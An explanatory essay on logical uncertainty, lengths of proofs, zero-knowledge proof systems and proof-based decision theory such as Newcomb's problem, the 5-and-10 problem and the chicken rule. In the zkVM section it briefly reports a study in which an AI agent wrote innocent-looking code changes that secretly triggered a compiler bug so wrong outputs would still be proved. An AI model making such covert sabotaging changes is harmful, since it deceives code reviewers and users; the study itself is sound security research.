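# Logical uncertainty and proving facts about programs that are too expensive to run

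## What it means to be uncertain about a program you can read

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation outputs, or about whether a mathematical sentence is true. Someone can have all the information that determines the answer and still be uncertain because they haven't derived it. Statisticians and philosophers have discussed the problem since at least 1950. More recently, researchers who study artificial agents have taken it up, because a program that reasons about other programs, or about itself, constantly encounters it.

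Consider two machines. The first is a sealed box. A ball dropped into the top comes out of one of two exits at the bottom, and nobody outside knows what mechanism determines which. The second is a printed program of ten legible lines that would print either 0 or 1 if it ran to the end. Nobody has run it because that would take longer than anyone can wait.

The box example comes from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They point out that opening the box may not help. A reasoner may see exactly which contraption is inside, understand every lever, and still be unable to work out where the ball will emerge, just as with a printed machine.

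*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose algorithm is known. An observer might be unsure of the computer's output because its input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and thinking alone cannot remove it. Or the computer might be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the observer has not had time to do. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking alone is enough to remove it. Most real situations mix the two. A poker player is empirically uncertain about an opponent's cards until seeing them, and may then still be logically uncertain about which hands they can make.

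Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their opening example of a claim that then had much evidence but no proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved it on 20 November 2026. The primes were the same after the proof as before it, and people had only worked out more of the consequences of axioms they already knew.

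### Why an agent cannot just run the program

The obvious way to learn what a program outputs is to run it, and often the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), a single server needed nearly 110 days to compute 314 trillion digits of π. Suppose we want to know whether the 10^100th digit is a 7. Even if later digits took no longer to compute than earlier ones, that server would need roughly 10^85 years to reach it. The digit still has a definite value, which a short program specifies completely. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives about 10% as the sensible probability of a 7, absent any other information about the digit.

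Some runs never end. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that fails. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually halt. If the conjecture is true, the program will run forever, but no finite part of the run will establish that it never halts.

The other obstacle is self-reference, which a faster computer would not remove. A program that models an agent's whole situation and returns a payoff calls the agent's own program as a subroutine, because the payoff depends on what the agent does. If the agent runs this model to learn the payoff, the model calls the agent, which runs the model again, and the process never returns an answer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same infinite loop between two agents that each run the other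 to see what it will do.

A program that finishes cannot learn its own output by simulating itself in full, however fast the hardware. Suppose the agent's program finishes in exactly t steps. A step-by-step simulation of the model contains a simulation of the agent's entire run, so it takes at least t steps, and the agent needs at least one more to act on the result. Its run would then last longer than t steps, which contradicts the supposition. The agent can still have its own source code, since programmers can use a standard trick called quining to write programs that refer to their own text. But it needs a way to work out its output in fewer steps than the run takes. Proof is one such method, and some agents choose their actions by proving what each would lead to.

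### Logical omniscience

Standard theories of belief don't allow for this kind of uncertainty because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge and finds it in systems where knowledge is closed under implication. In such a system, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all the theorems.

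Probability theory makes the same assumption in its rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim's probability must be 0. Either way, the Bayesian cannot give the modest answer of one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues date recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

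This idealisation matters because the theory is also supposed to guide conduct, and there it gives bad advice. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, noticed that under the theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute the digit first, even when the computing costs more than the prize. Hacking called the problem entirely general and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without falling into paradox.

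Omniscience is also hard to remove, because Bayes' rule depends on it. The rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

The term P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and calculating it requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Suppose a sealed computer prints a single bit. It either tossed a fair coin or printed the parity of the 10^100th digit of π, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and the computer prints 1. If the digit is odd, the π hypothesis predicted the result with certainty and its probability rises to two thirds, but if the digit is even, the hypothesis is refuted and its probability drops to zero. The reasoner has seen the evidence and fully understands both hypotheses, but still cannot tell which update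 to make. Entering one half for the unknown term helps little, because both hypotheses then predict the bit equally well and the observation changes nothing. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to weighing on a scale without knowing which pan the weights belong in.

A related puzzle is how much a proof of one mathematical statement should raise confidence in another. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weakened form of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. The full conjecture, still open at the time, implies this weaker one, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner who has noticed this implication should divide the old probability of the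 full conjecture by the old probability of the weaker one. Someone who had given the weaker form 90% would raise their probability for the full conjecture by a ninth of its old value. The standard theory can't describe this change, because it assumes an omniscient reasoner, who had given the weaker form 100% all along and so learns nothing from the proof.

### From agents to sentences of arithmetic

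MIRI's researchers came to the problem by studying agents that reason about themselves and their successors. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how an agent could responsibly build, or turn itself into, a more intelligent system. The agent cannot check in advance what its successor would do in every case, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. So it has to reason about a program that it may have written but whose outputs it cannot list. They argue that an agent faces a milder form of the same problem whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their follow-up paper on the subject, described a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output, and said that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed.

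To make the problem tractable, Soares and Fallenstein narrowed it to uncertainty about sentences in a formal language, an approach that goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. They call this a starting point and doubt that it captures everything a realistic agent does. But the restriction excludes less than it seems to. For the contraption in the box, for example, one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if the ball leaves by the left-hand exit.

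### Proofs and provability

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition, multiplication and induction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) defines PA's language in the usual way. Variables range over the natural numbers, the number n is written as the successor symbol applied n times to 0, and a sentence is a formula in which "for all" or "there exists" governs every variable.

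A system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, a weaker condition that every sound system meets. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it when written out in full. A bounded proof search checks every candidate up to a fixed length k and then stops. It always finishes, but it can take a very long time, because an alphabet of thirty symbols gives more than 10^147 strings of length 100.

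Gödel coding gives every formula and every proof a number, so that "x codes a proof of the formula coded by y" is an arithmetical relation that a machine can check. Sentences of PA can therefore describe proofs in PA and, by the same method, the steps of any program's run.

The sentence □φ states that φ has a proof, and □_k φ states that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Finitely many checks can settle whether □_k φ is true, but □φ sets no limit on how long the proof might be.

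Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns the step from "provable" to "true". If PA proves the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA already proves φ. In symbols, as Demski and Garrabrant give it:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, so the sentence □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") is true for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves this sentence only if it also proves φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein saw a practical obstacle here for an agent that relies on formal proof. Such an agent would like to argue that its successor's conclusions are true because the successor reasons as it does and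 its own reasoning is sound, but it cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound.

Let φ be the sentence "the program outputs 1". An agent searching for a proof of φ can get several kinds of negative result, which are easy to confuse.

The search may find no proof of length up to k. Then □_k φ is false, but φ may still be true. If the program outputs 1, PA proves it, because writing out the finished run step by step gives a proof, but every such proof may be longer than k. A sentence about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture, might be true and have no proof in PA at all. An agent that has searched all strings of up to a million symbols without finding a proof of Goldbach's conjecture has learned that any proof is longer than that, but it has no counterexample.

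A proof of the negation, ¬φ, is much stronger. Given that PA is sound, it means the program does not output 1, so searching further for a proof of φ is pointless.

A proof that φ has no proof is a result about proofs, not about the program's run. If it rules out only proofs of k symbols or fewer, it may leave the program's output undecided, since a longer proof of φ may exist. When φ has no proof that short, PA can always prove this in principle by checking every candidate, though the check may take far too long to carry out. Without a length limit, PA can never prove that φ has no proof, assuming PA is consistent. Suppose PA proved ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. It would then also prove □φ → φ, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. By Löb's theorem, it would prove φ. But whenever PA proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so, which gives □φ and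 contradicts ¬□φ. PA therefore cannot prove ¬□φ even when it refutes φ, as it does when φ is 0 = 1.

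## How a short proof can settle a long computation, and when it cannot

An execution trace records the contents of a program's memory after each step of a finished run. It already serves as a proof of the output, because anyone can check a line by applying one instruction to the line above. For example, a program might start with 1 and repeatedly multiply by 7, keeping only the last digit. After four rounds, its trace is 1, 7, 9, 3, 1, and the final entry is the output.

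A proof that traces every step of a program's run saves no work. Its length is roughly the number of steps times the space needed to describe one step, so an hour's run at 3 billion steps per second gives a proof of more than 10 trillion lines. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, treats the size of a proof as the counterpart of a program's running time. Someone who cannot wait for the program to finish therefore needs a proof that skips most of the steps.

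### Three lines in place of 10^100 steps

Suppose the same program runs for 10^100 rounds, so that it outputs the last digit of 7 to the power 10^100. No computer could finish the run, but three lines settle the result:

- 7^4 = 2401, which ends in 1.
- 10^100 = 4 · m, where m = 25 · 10^98, so 7^(10^100) = (7^4)^m.
- A product of numbers that end in 1 also ends in 1, so (7^4)^m ends in 1.

The program therefore outputs 1. Peano arithmetic proves the last line by induction, because the claim holds for m = 1, and if it holds for m, it holds for m + 1. Induction covers every m at once, so the proof for 10^100 rounds is hardly longer than the proof for a million.

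The length of a proof depends on how its numbers are written. If the exponent were written as 0 with 10^100 successor symbols in front of it, it alone would be as long as the run. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, measures proofs with numbers written in binary, where this exponent has only 333 digits.

A faster program can also find the answer. It squares 7 repeatedly, keeping only the last digit each time, to get the last digits of 7^2, 7^4, 7^8 and so on, then multiplies the right ones together. This takes fewer than 700 multiplications. But using the result to learn what the slow program outputs requires a proof that the two programs always agree. That proof is also short and again uses induction.

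Another program replaces the multiplication with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. The program starts from a fixed string, applies the function 10^30 times, each time to the previous result, and outputs the last bit of the final string. Each round needs the previous round's result, so extra computers don't help. At a billion rounds per second, the run would take about 30 trillion years.

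The last digits of the powers of 7 were easy to predict because they repeat every four rounds. The hash values must also repeat eventually, since there are only 2^256 of them, but if the function behaves like a random one, the first repetition should come only after about 10^38 rounds. Nobody knows a useful regularity before then, so for now the best estimate is that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

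### Why no general shortcut exists

Nobody has proved that the hash computation lacks a shortcut. But a simple argument shows that no single method gives a shortcut for every program. Suppose a program A takes the text of any program P and any number T, and correctly outputs "yes" or "no" to the question whether P outputs 1 within T steps. Suppose also that A always finishes well before T steps have passed. Then a programmer could write a program D that does the following:

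1. Obtain D's own source code by quining.
2. Run A on that code with the limit T.
3. Output 0 if A's answer is "yes", and 1 if it is "no".

D needs only a few more steps than A, so it finishes within T steps. It outputs 0 if A answers "yes" and 1 if A answers "no", so A is wrong either way. Any such predictor therefore either makes mistakes or sometimes takes about as long as the program it is predicting.

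Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of construction, called a diagonal argument, to prove the time hierarchy theorem in 1965, which states that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. In its standard form, for any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, there is a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in about f(n) · log f(n) steps but not in substantially fewer than f(n). The logarithm accounts for the extra steps needed to simulate another machine while counting its steps.

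The theorem concerns methods that must handle infinitely many inputs, and it implies nothing about a single program with a fixed input. The last bit of the hash computation is either 0 or 1, so either "print 0" or "print 1" gives the right answer immediately, but nobody knows which. The theorem also does not imply that typical programs are hard to predict, since D was built specifically to defeat A.

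A program that defeats a predictor can have a very short proof of its behaviour. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system A that may answer "don't know" but never makes a false claim. Their program asks A whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A answers "no", the program halts; otherwise it loops forever.

This program cannot halt within T steps, because it halts only if A has answered that the program will not halt in time, and A is never wrong. This proof is the same length however large T is. Yet A cannot give this answer early, because the program would then halt within the limit and make the answer false. Panigrahy and Sharan show that if A runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a small constant, it must answer "don't know".

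Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system that is accurate, and that people assume to be accurate, cannot match human reasoning on every problem. The mathematics is correct, but the contrast with humans is weaker than it sounds. The short proof relies on the premise that A is never wrong, which an outsider can safely act on but A cannot. A person who followed a fixed procedure would face the same difficulty with a program built around that procedure. Panigrahy and Sharan also note that if A is extended to handle the troublesome program, someone can build a new one for the extended system.

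The time hierarchy theorem also leaves open whether every long run has a short proof in some proof system. It limits how quickly a program can find answers, but short proofs might exist and be hard to find. Ruling out short proofs for every long run would require a lower bound on the time taken by a machine that guesses a proof and then checks it. Pudlak explains that such a bound applies to the length of proofs in every proof system. In 1998 he wrote that mathematicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

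### Stronger systems can have much shorter proofs

Self-reference can produce an artificial statement that has only long proofs. Let G be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with at most 10^100 symbols". If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic would have proved G even though G was false. Peano arithmetic is sound, so there is no such proof, and G is true. Peano arithmetic does prove G, since checking every string of up to 10^100 symbols is a finite calculation, but all its proofs of G are longer than 10^100 symbols.

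Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent gives a stronger system that can prove G in about a page. If Peano arithmetic had a short proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. It would then be inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. The same page shows that a program searching all strings of up to 10^100 symbols for a Peano arithmetic proof of G will find none.

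Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936, now called his speed-up theorem. It concerns arithmetic of successive orders, starting with Peano arithmetic, which quantifies only over numbers, and second-order arithmetic, which also quantifies over sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, each system has a theorem with a proof of some length n in the system one order higher but no proof of length f(n) or less in the original system.

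Gödel never published a proof. According to Buss (1994), Andrzej Mostowski in 1952 and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971 proved the result for length measured in symbols. Gödel had counted steps of inference instead. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* gave the first publicly known proof for that measure in the usual language of arithmetic.

Harvey Friedman found an example about finite trees (branching diagrams) rather than proofs. It concerns sequences of trees in which the k-th tree has at most k + 10 vertices. If such a sequence is long enough, one of its trees must fit inside a later one. A program that tries lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one that is long enough will therefore halt. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof that such a length exists. Peano arithmetic can also prove this, but the number of symbols in its shortest proof is at least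 the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

An agent should not simply adopt the strongest system it can write down, because that system may be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system has short proofs of everything, including the wrong output of every program. A shorter proof in a stronger system is only as reliable as the added axioms it uses, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the weaker system cannot prove that those axioms are consistent.

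### Finding a proof costs more than checking one

Pudlak requires that, under any notion of proof, a machine can check a proof in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. Finding a proof can take vastly longer. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, an exhaustive search up to length k goes through slightly more than 30^k strings. A machine that checked 10^18 strings per second would need about five months to try every string of up to 17 symbols, and almost 13 years for up to 18.

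So exhaustive search for a proof is rarely faster than running the program. For a run of 10^100 steps, it can be faster only if the proof has at most 67 symbols, even if checking a string takes one step. The three-line proof about the powers of 7 is longer than that in ordinary notation, and much longer when written out in Peano arithmetic. People find it by noticing that 7^4 ends in 1, which narrows the search.

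In a 1956 letter quoted by Buss, Gödel asked John von Neumann how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel thought it possible that the number would grow only in proportion to n or n². If it did, he wrote, a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

Such a machine would settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Gödel stated in the letter, and Buss later proved, that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n on the standard model of computation. That lower bound is far below 30^n, and most of the gap remains unexplained.

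Buss argues informally against Gödel's possibility. A fast general method would make it easy to tell whether a proof of moderate length exists. But mathematics has been difficult for people and machines even when they work together, and some of the difficult questions are about whether such a proof exists. This experience is evidence against a fast general method, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

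### Convincing someone who cannot run the program

Someone who has run a program may want to convince a person who can't run it that the result is correct. Sending the trace doesn't help, because reading it takes as long as the run. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved the PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs. As Pudlak summarises it, a prover can write a proof in a form that a checker can verify with high probability by reading only a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

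Encoding the trace so that any error spreads makes it possible to catch one wrong line among trillions with a few random checks. One such encoding uses polynomials over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the field has 2 billion elements, the chance that a random point misses the difference is less than 1 in 1,000. With ten independent points, the chance that all of them miss it is below 1 in 10^30.

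Programmers now use cryptographic methods derived from this idea in systems called zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how they work. The prover runs the program and records the trace as a table with one row per instruction. Every row must satisfy certain equations. For an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs modulo 2^32, the number of values a 32-bit register can hold. The prover encodes the table as polynomials and publishes a short cryptographic commitment to them, which makes it infeasible to change the table afterwards. A single final proof shows that all the equations hold. Cryptographers call it succinct because it is far smaller than the trace.

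A succinct proof gives a different guarantee from a formal one. In a sound formal system, false sentences have no proofs. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) write in *Proving the Wrong Program* that, with a zkVM, a dishonest prover cannot convince the checker of a false statement "except with negligible probability". In practice, the guarantee also depends on how much computation a forger can do. Engineers measure security in bits, and 100 bits means a forgery should take about 2^100 operations.

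Some of these estimates rest on mathematical conjectures. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported that researchers had recently disproved several of the conjectures, so a system advertised at 100 bits of security might offer only 80. Forging a proof would then take about a million times less computation.

A succinct proof also covers the compiled program, not the source code that people read. Tan and colleagues tested 88 known compiler bugs on a zkVM called SP1, and 48 led to a wrong output that the system would still have proved. They found no sign that the bugs accidentally changed the results of existing programs, but an attacker could exploit them. For about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote innocent-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. In one, an image editor, the source code darkened a photo but the compiled program left it unchanged.

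The proof system can also have bugs. Tan and colleagues describe a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million, even though Payy's own code was correct. Formal proofs depend on software too, but a checker for Peano arithmetic can be a small program that many people inspect.

For logical uncertainty, the most important difference is that somebody still has to run the program to produce a succinct proof. The argument about 7^4 settles a run that no one could ever finish, and it works for every exponent divisible by 4. A succinct proof establishes one output of one completed run, so it cannot help with the 10^30 rounds of hashing. It also doesn't explain why the program gives that output.

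The prover also has to do much more work than the program itself. *ZK-Tracer* (2026) states that a zkVM can be hundreds of thousands to millions of times slower than ordinary execution. Graphics processors reduce the delay considerably. In 2025 ZKsync, which develops a zkVM, reported proving 8.5 million program cycles per second on a single high-end graphics processor. That is still about 350 times slower than an ordinary processor core running 3 billion cycles per second.

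For large programs, checking a proof is much faster than making one. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) produced proofs of compiler runs. Making a proof took longer as the size of the compiled program grew, but checking it typically took about 50 seconds regardless of size.

The most closely watched proving times and costs come from Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Computers called validators normally check each block by running its transactions again. Kadianakis reported that during 2025 the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost fell by a factor of 45. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a system called OpenVM needed an average of 5 seconds with four GPUs, at 100 bits of security and with proofs smaller than 300 kilobytes.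 According to *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (EconoTimes, 2026), ZKsync reported in October 2026 that it had used one GPU to prove 7,200 consecutive blocks, 99% of them within 10 seconds each.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle, but developers don't yet rely on the proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial on an Ethereum test network that had produced more than 36,000 proofs by late October. The engineer running the trial advised validators to keep executing every block themselves.

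## Choosing an action by proving what it implies

If an agent cannot learn its payoff by running the program it is part of, it can instead look for proofs of statements of the form "if I return this action, the program returns that payoff". It can search for a proof about every action before choosing one.

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned this idea into a procedure. The model has two functions. The world program, world(), takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent's program, agent(), returns a whole number that stands for an action. world() calls agent(), and agent() has the source code of both. The agent then does the following:

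1. Check every proof up to a fixed maximum length, and collect the theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U".
2. Pick the theorem with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that theorem.

Slepnev built on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent looks for the best rule of behaviour for its algorithm to follow, taking into account everything else in the world that depends on what the algorithm does.

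### Newcomb's problem as a program

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has already filled the closed box, and put the million in only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. As a program, this might be:

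```
def world():
    predicted = agent()
    closed = 1000000 if predicted == 1 else 0
    chosen = agent()
    if chosen == 1:
        return closed
    return closed + 1000
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both return the same number, because agent() has no input and uses no randomness. If agent()==1, the closed box holds 1,000,000 and world() returns that amount. If agent()==2, the closed box is empty and world() returns 1,000. Both proofs are short and use nothing from the agent's own code. The agent finds them and returns 1.

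Many decision theorists would take both boxes, arguing that the money is already in place, so taking the second box always adds $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace this reasoning to the standard causal theory, which changes the agent's action while holding constant everything the action does not physically cause. In the program, that means imagining a run in which the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. No such run exists, and the proof search never considers one, because the assumption "agent()==2" applies to both calls.

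This version of the problem can be solved without proofs. A programmer could replace both calls with 1, run the result, replace them with 2, run it again, and compare. Proof search becomes useful when the predictor's code differs from the agent's. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov replaces the first call with agent2(), which always returns the same number as agent() but may have completely different code. An agent that only looked for calls to agent() would find just the second call, treat the prediction as fixed, and take both boxes for $1,000. A proof-searching agent can first prove that agent2()==agent(), then prove the two theorems as before.

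The agent doesn't need to be told that the prediction depends on its choice. It can discover this dependence by proving a theorem, but only if the theorem has a proof within the length limit. Nesov thinks stating the dependence explicitly can even be harmful. If the programmer passes the agent's action to the world program as an input, it is easy to treat that input as the only thing the agent affects and overlook agent2(). Nesov advises putting the agent's code back into the world program, so that no inputs remain, and letting the agent work out all the dependencies.

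### How an agent can control a program with no inputs

The output of a program with no inputs follows from its code alone, but Nesov argues that the agent still has something to decide. It usually cannot work out the output beforehand, and it settles the truth of some sentences by acting. For example, it makes "agent()==1" true by returning 1. Together with the theorem "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000", this also settles what world() returns. Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent's influence extends to every part of the program that logically depends on its output, wherever that part is.

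The theorem about taking both boxes has a false "if" part, since the agent returns 1. A conditional with a false "if" part is true regardless of its "then" part, so "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000" is also true. If the agent proved this, it would expect $5 million for taking both boxes.

The agent cannot prove this within its limit. If it did, and 5,000,000 was the largest payoff it found, it would return 2. That would make the "if" part true, but world() would return 1,000. Peano arithmetic (PA) would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible because PA is sound. The same reasoning shows that the agent always receives exactly the largest payoff it has proved for any action. If the true theorem about the best action's payoff has a proof within the limit, the agent gets that payoff.

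The agent cannot follow this argument itself, because the argument assumes that PA never proves a falsehood, and PA cannot prove even its own consistency. If the agent could follow it, it would conclude that it will return 1 and could then prove anything about returning 2. The trace of the agent's finished run does give a proof that agent()==1, but that proof includes the entire search and is therefore much longer than the limit.

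Slepnev warned that the method works only for an agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs "Low". Outputting "High", "Med" or "Low" would bring a payoff of 3, 2 or 1, respectively. PA easily proves that the program does not output "Med", so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". A proof search that finds this theorem first will name "Med" as the best choice. The error goes uncorrected because the searcher's conclusion does not affect what the other program outputs.

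### The 5-and-10 problem

The guarantee also requires the agent to check every proof up to a high enough limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) criticizes this limit as a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. A natural alternative is to stop searching once the agent has proved one payoff for each action, but this can lead to a bad choice in a very easy problem.

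The agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the bill it takes and U the payoff. The world program returns 5 if A=5 and 10 if A=10. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how the agent can end up with the $5. In the derivation below, asterisks mark the two steps that require the agent to know its search order.

1. PA proves A=5 → U=5, straight from the world program's code.
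2. PA proves that this theorem has a proof.
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof, and finds it before a proof of any other payoff for A=5.
4. Now suppose that A=5 has a proof.
5. Then A≠10 has a proof too, because the agent takes only one bill.
6. Then A=10 → U=0 has a proof, because PA refutes its "if" part.
7. (*) Then the agent finds this proof before a proof of any other payoff for A=10.
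8. The agent therefore compares a payoff of 5 with a payoff of 0, and takes the $5. So PA proves □(A=5) → A=5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A=5.

Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5, and it has made no logical mistake. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent does not take the $10. Such a proof is called spurious. It is valid, but its conclusion holds only because the agent provably does not take the action.

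The true theorem A=10 → U=10 also has a proof, and the agent would choose correctly if it found that proof first. Step 7 therefore works only if PA can prove that the agent would reach the payoff of 0 before the payoff of 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that the marked steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same derivation with the two bills swapped would prove A=10, and PA would be inconsistent.

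Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that seems biased towards the right answer. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more than the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. Yet if its search is long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes P true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. A longer search does not help, because the agent's own choice makes P true.

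Starting the search with short proofs solves the problem as stated, because the true theorems follow from a few lines of code. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they hardly get longer when the world program becomes harder to predict.

### A valid proof that recommends the wrong action

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a case in which another program, Q, is designed to exploit this weakness. The agent receives a proof from Q and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as every alternative, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides on its own. This policy looks safe because the agent never acts on an invalid proof.

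The world program returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Let X be the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of X, and hands it to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it, and the agent accepts it and takes action 1. The first half of X is then true because of the world program's code, and the second half is true because the agent takes no other action. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5.

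The argument holds for a loss of any size. If the other action returned a million, Q could still find its proof, and the agent would still take the 5.

An agent could do the same thing to itself by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it returns the 10. A proof that the other action is better then has to cover that computation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 can leave it out and stay short. Slepnev observes that an agent might fail merely because its designer had it start with the actions likely to have shorter proofs.

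Readers of Slepnev's 2011 model suggested filtering out the spurious theorems. One proposal was to reject a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that small, malicious changes to the formal system can defeat this test by making some proofs longer than others. Another proposal was to accept only theorems that the agent can prove without looking at its own code. That works for the simple version of Newcomb's problem but would fail for the version with agent2(), where the agent has to compare its code with the predictor's.

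### The chicken rule

Nesov found a way to stop spurious proofs from existing in the first place. In April 2011 Nesov formulated the rule that an agent should immediately perform any action that it proves to be impossible. Slepnev's 2011 model puts the rule at the start of the agent's program. The model assumes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof. The agent works as follows:

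1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves the action leads to.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". The agent never acts on this step. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, it proves no such statement about any action.

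The chicken rule breaks the derivation of A=5 at step 8. If A=5 has a proof, then so does A≠10, and the rule now makes the agent take the $10. The derivation can no longer get from the provability of A=5 to A=5, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Slepnev uses a similar argument to show that the agent solves Newcomb's problem. If PA proved that taking the closed box alone yields 42, it would also prove that the agent does not take that box alone, because it already proves that doing so yields 1,000,000. The chicken rule would then make the agent take that box alone, which again contradicts the soundness of PA.

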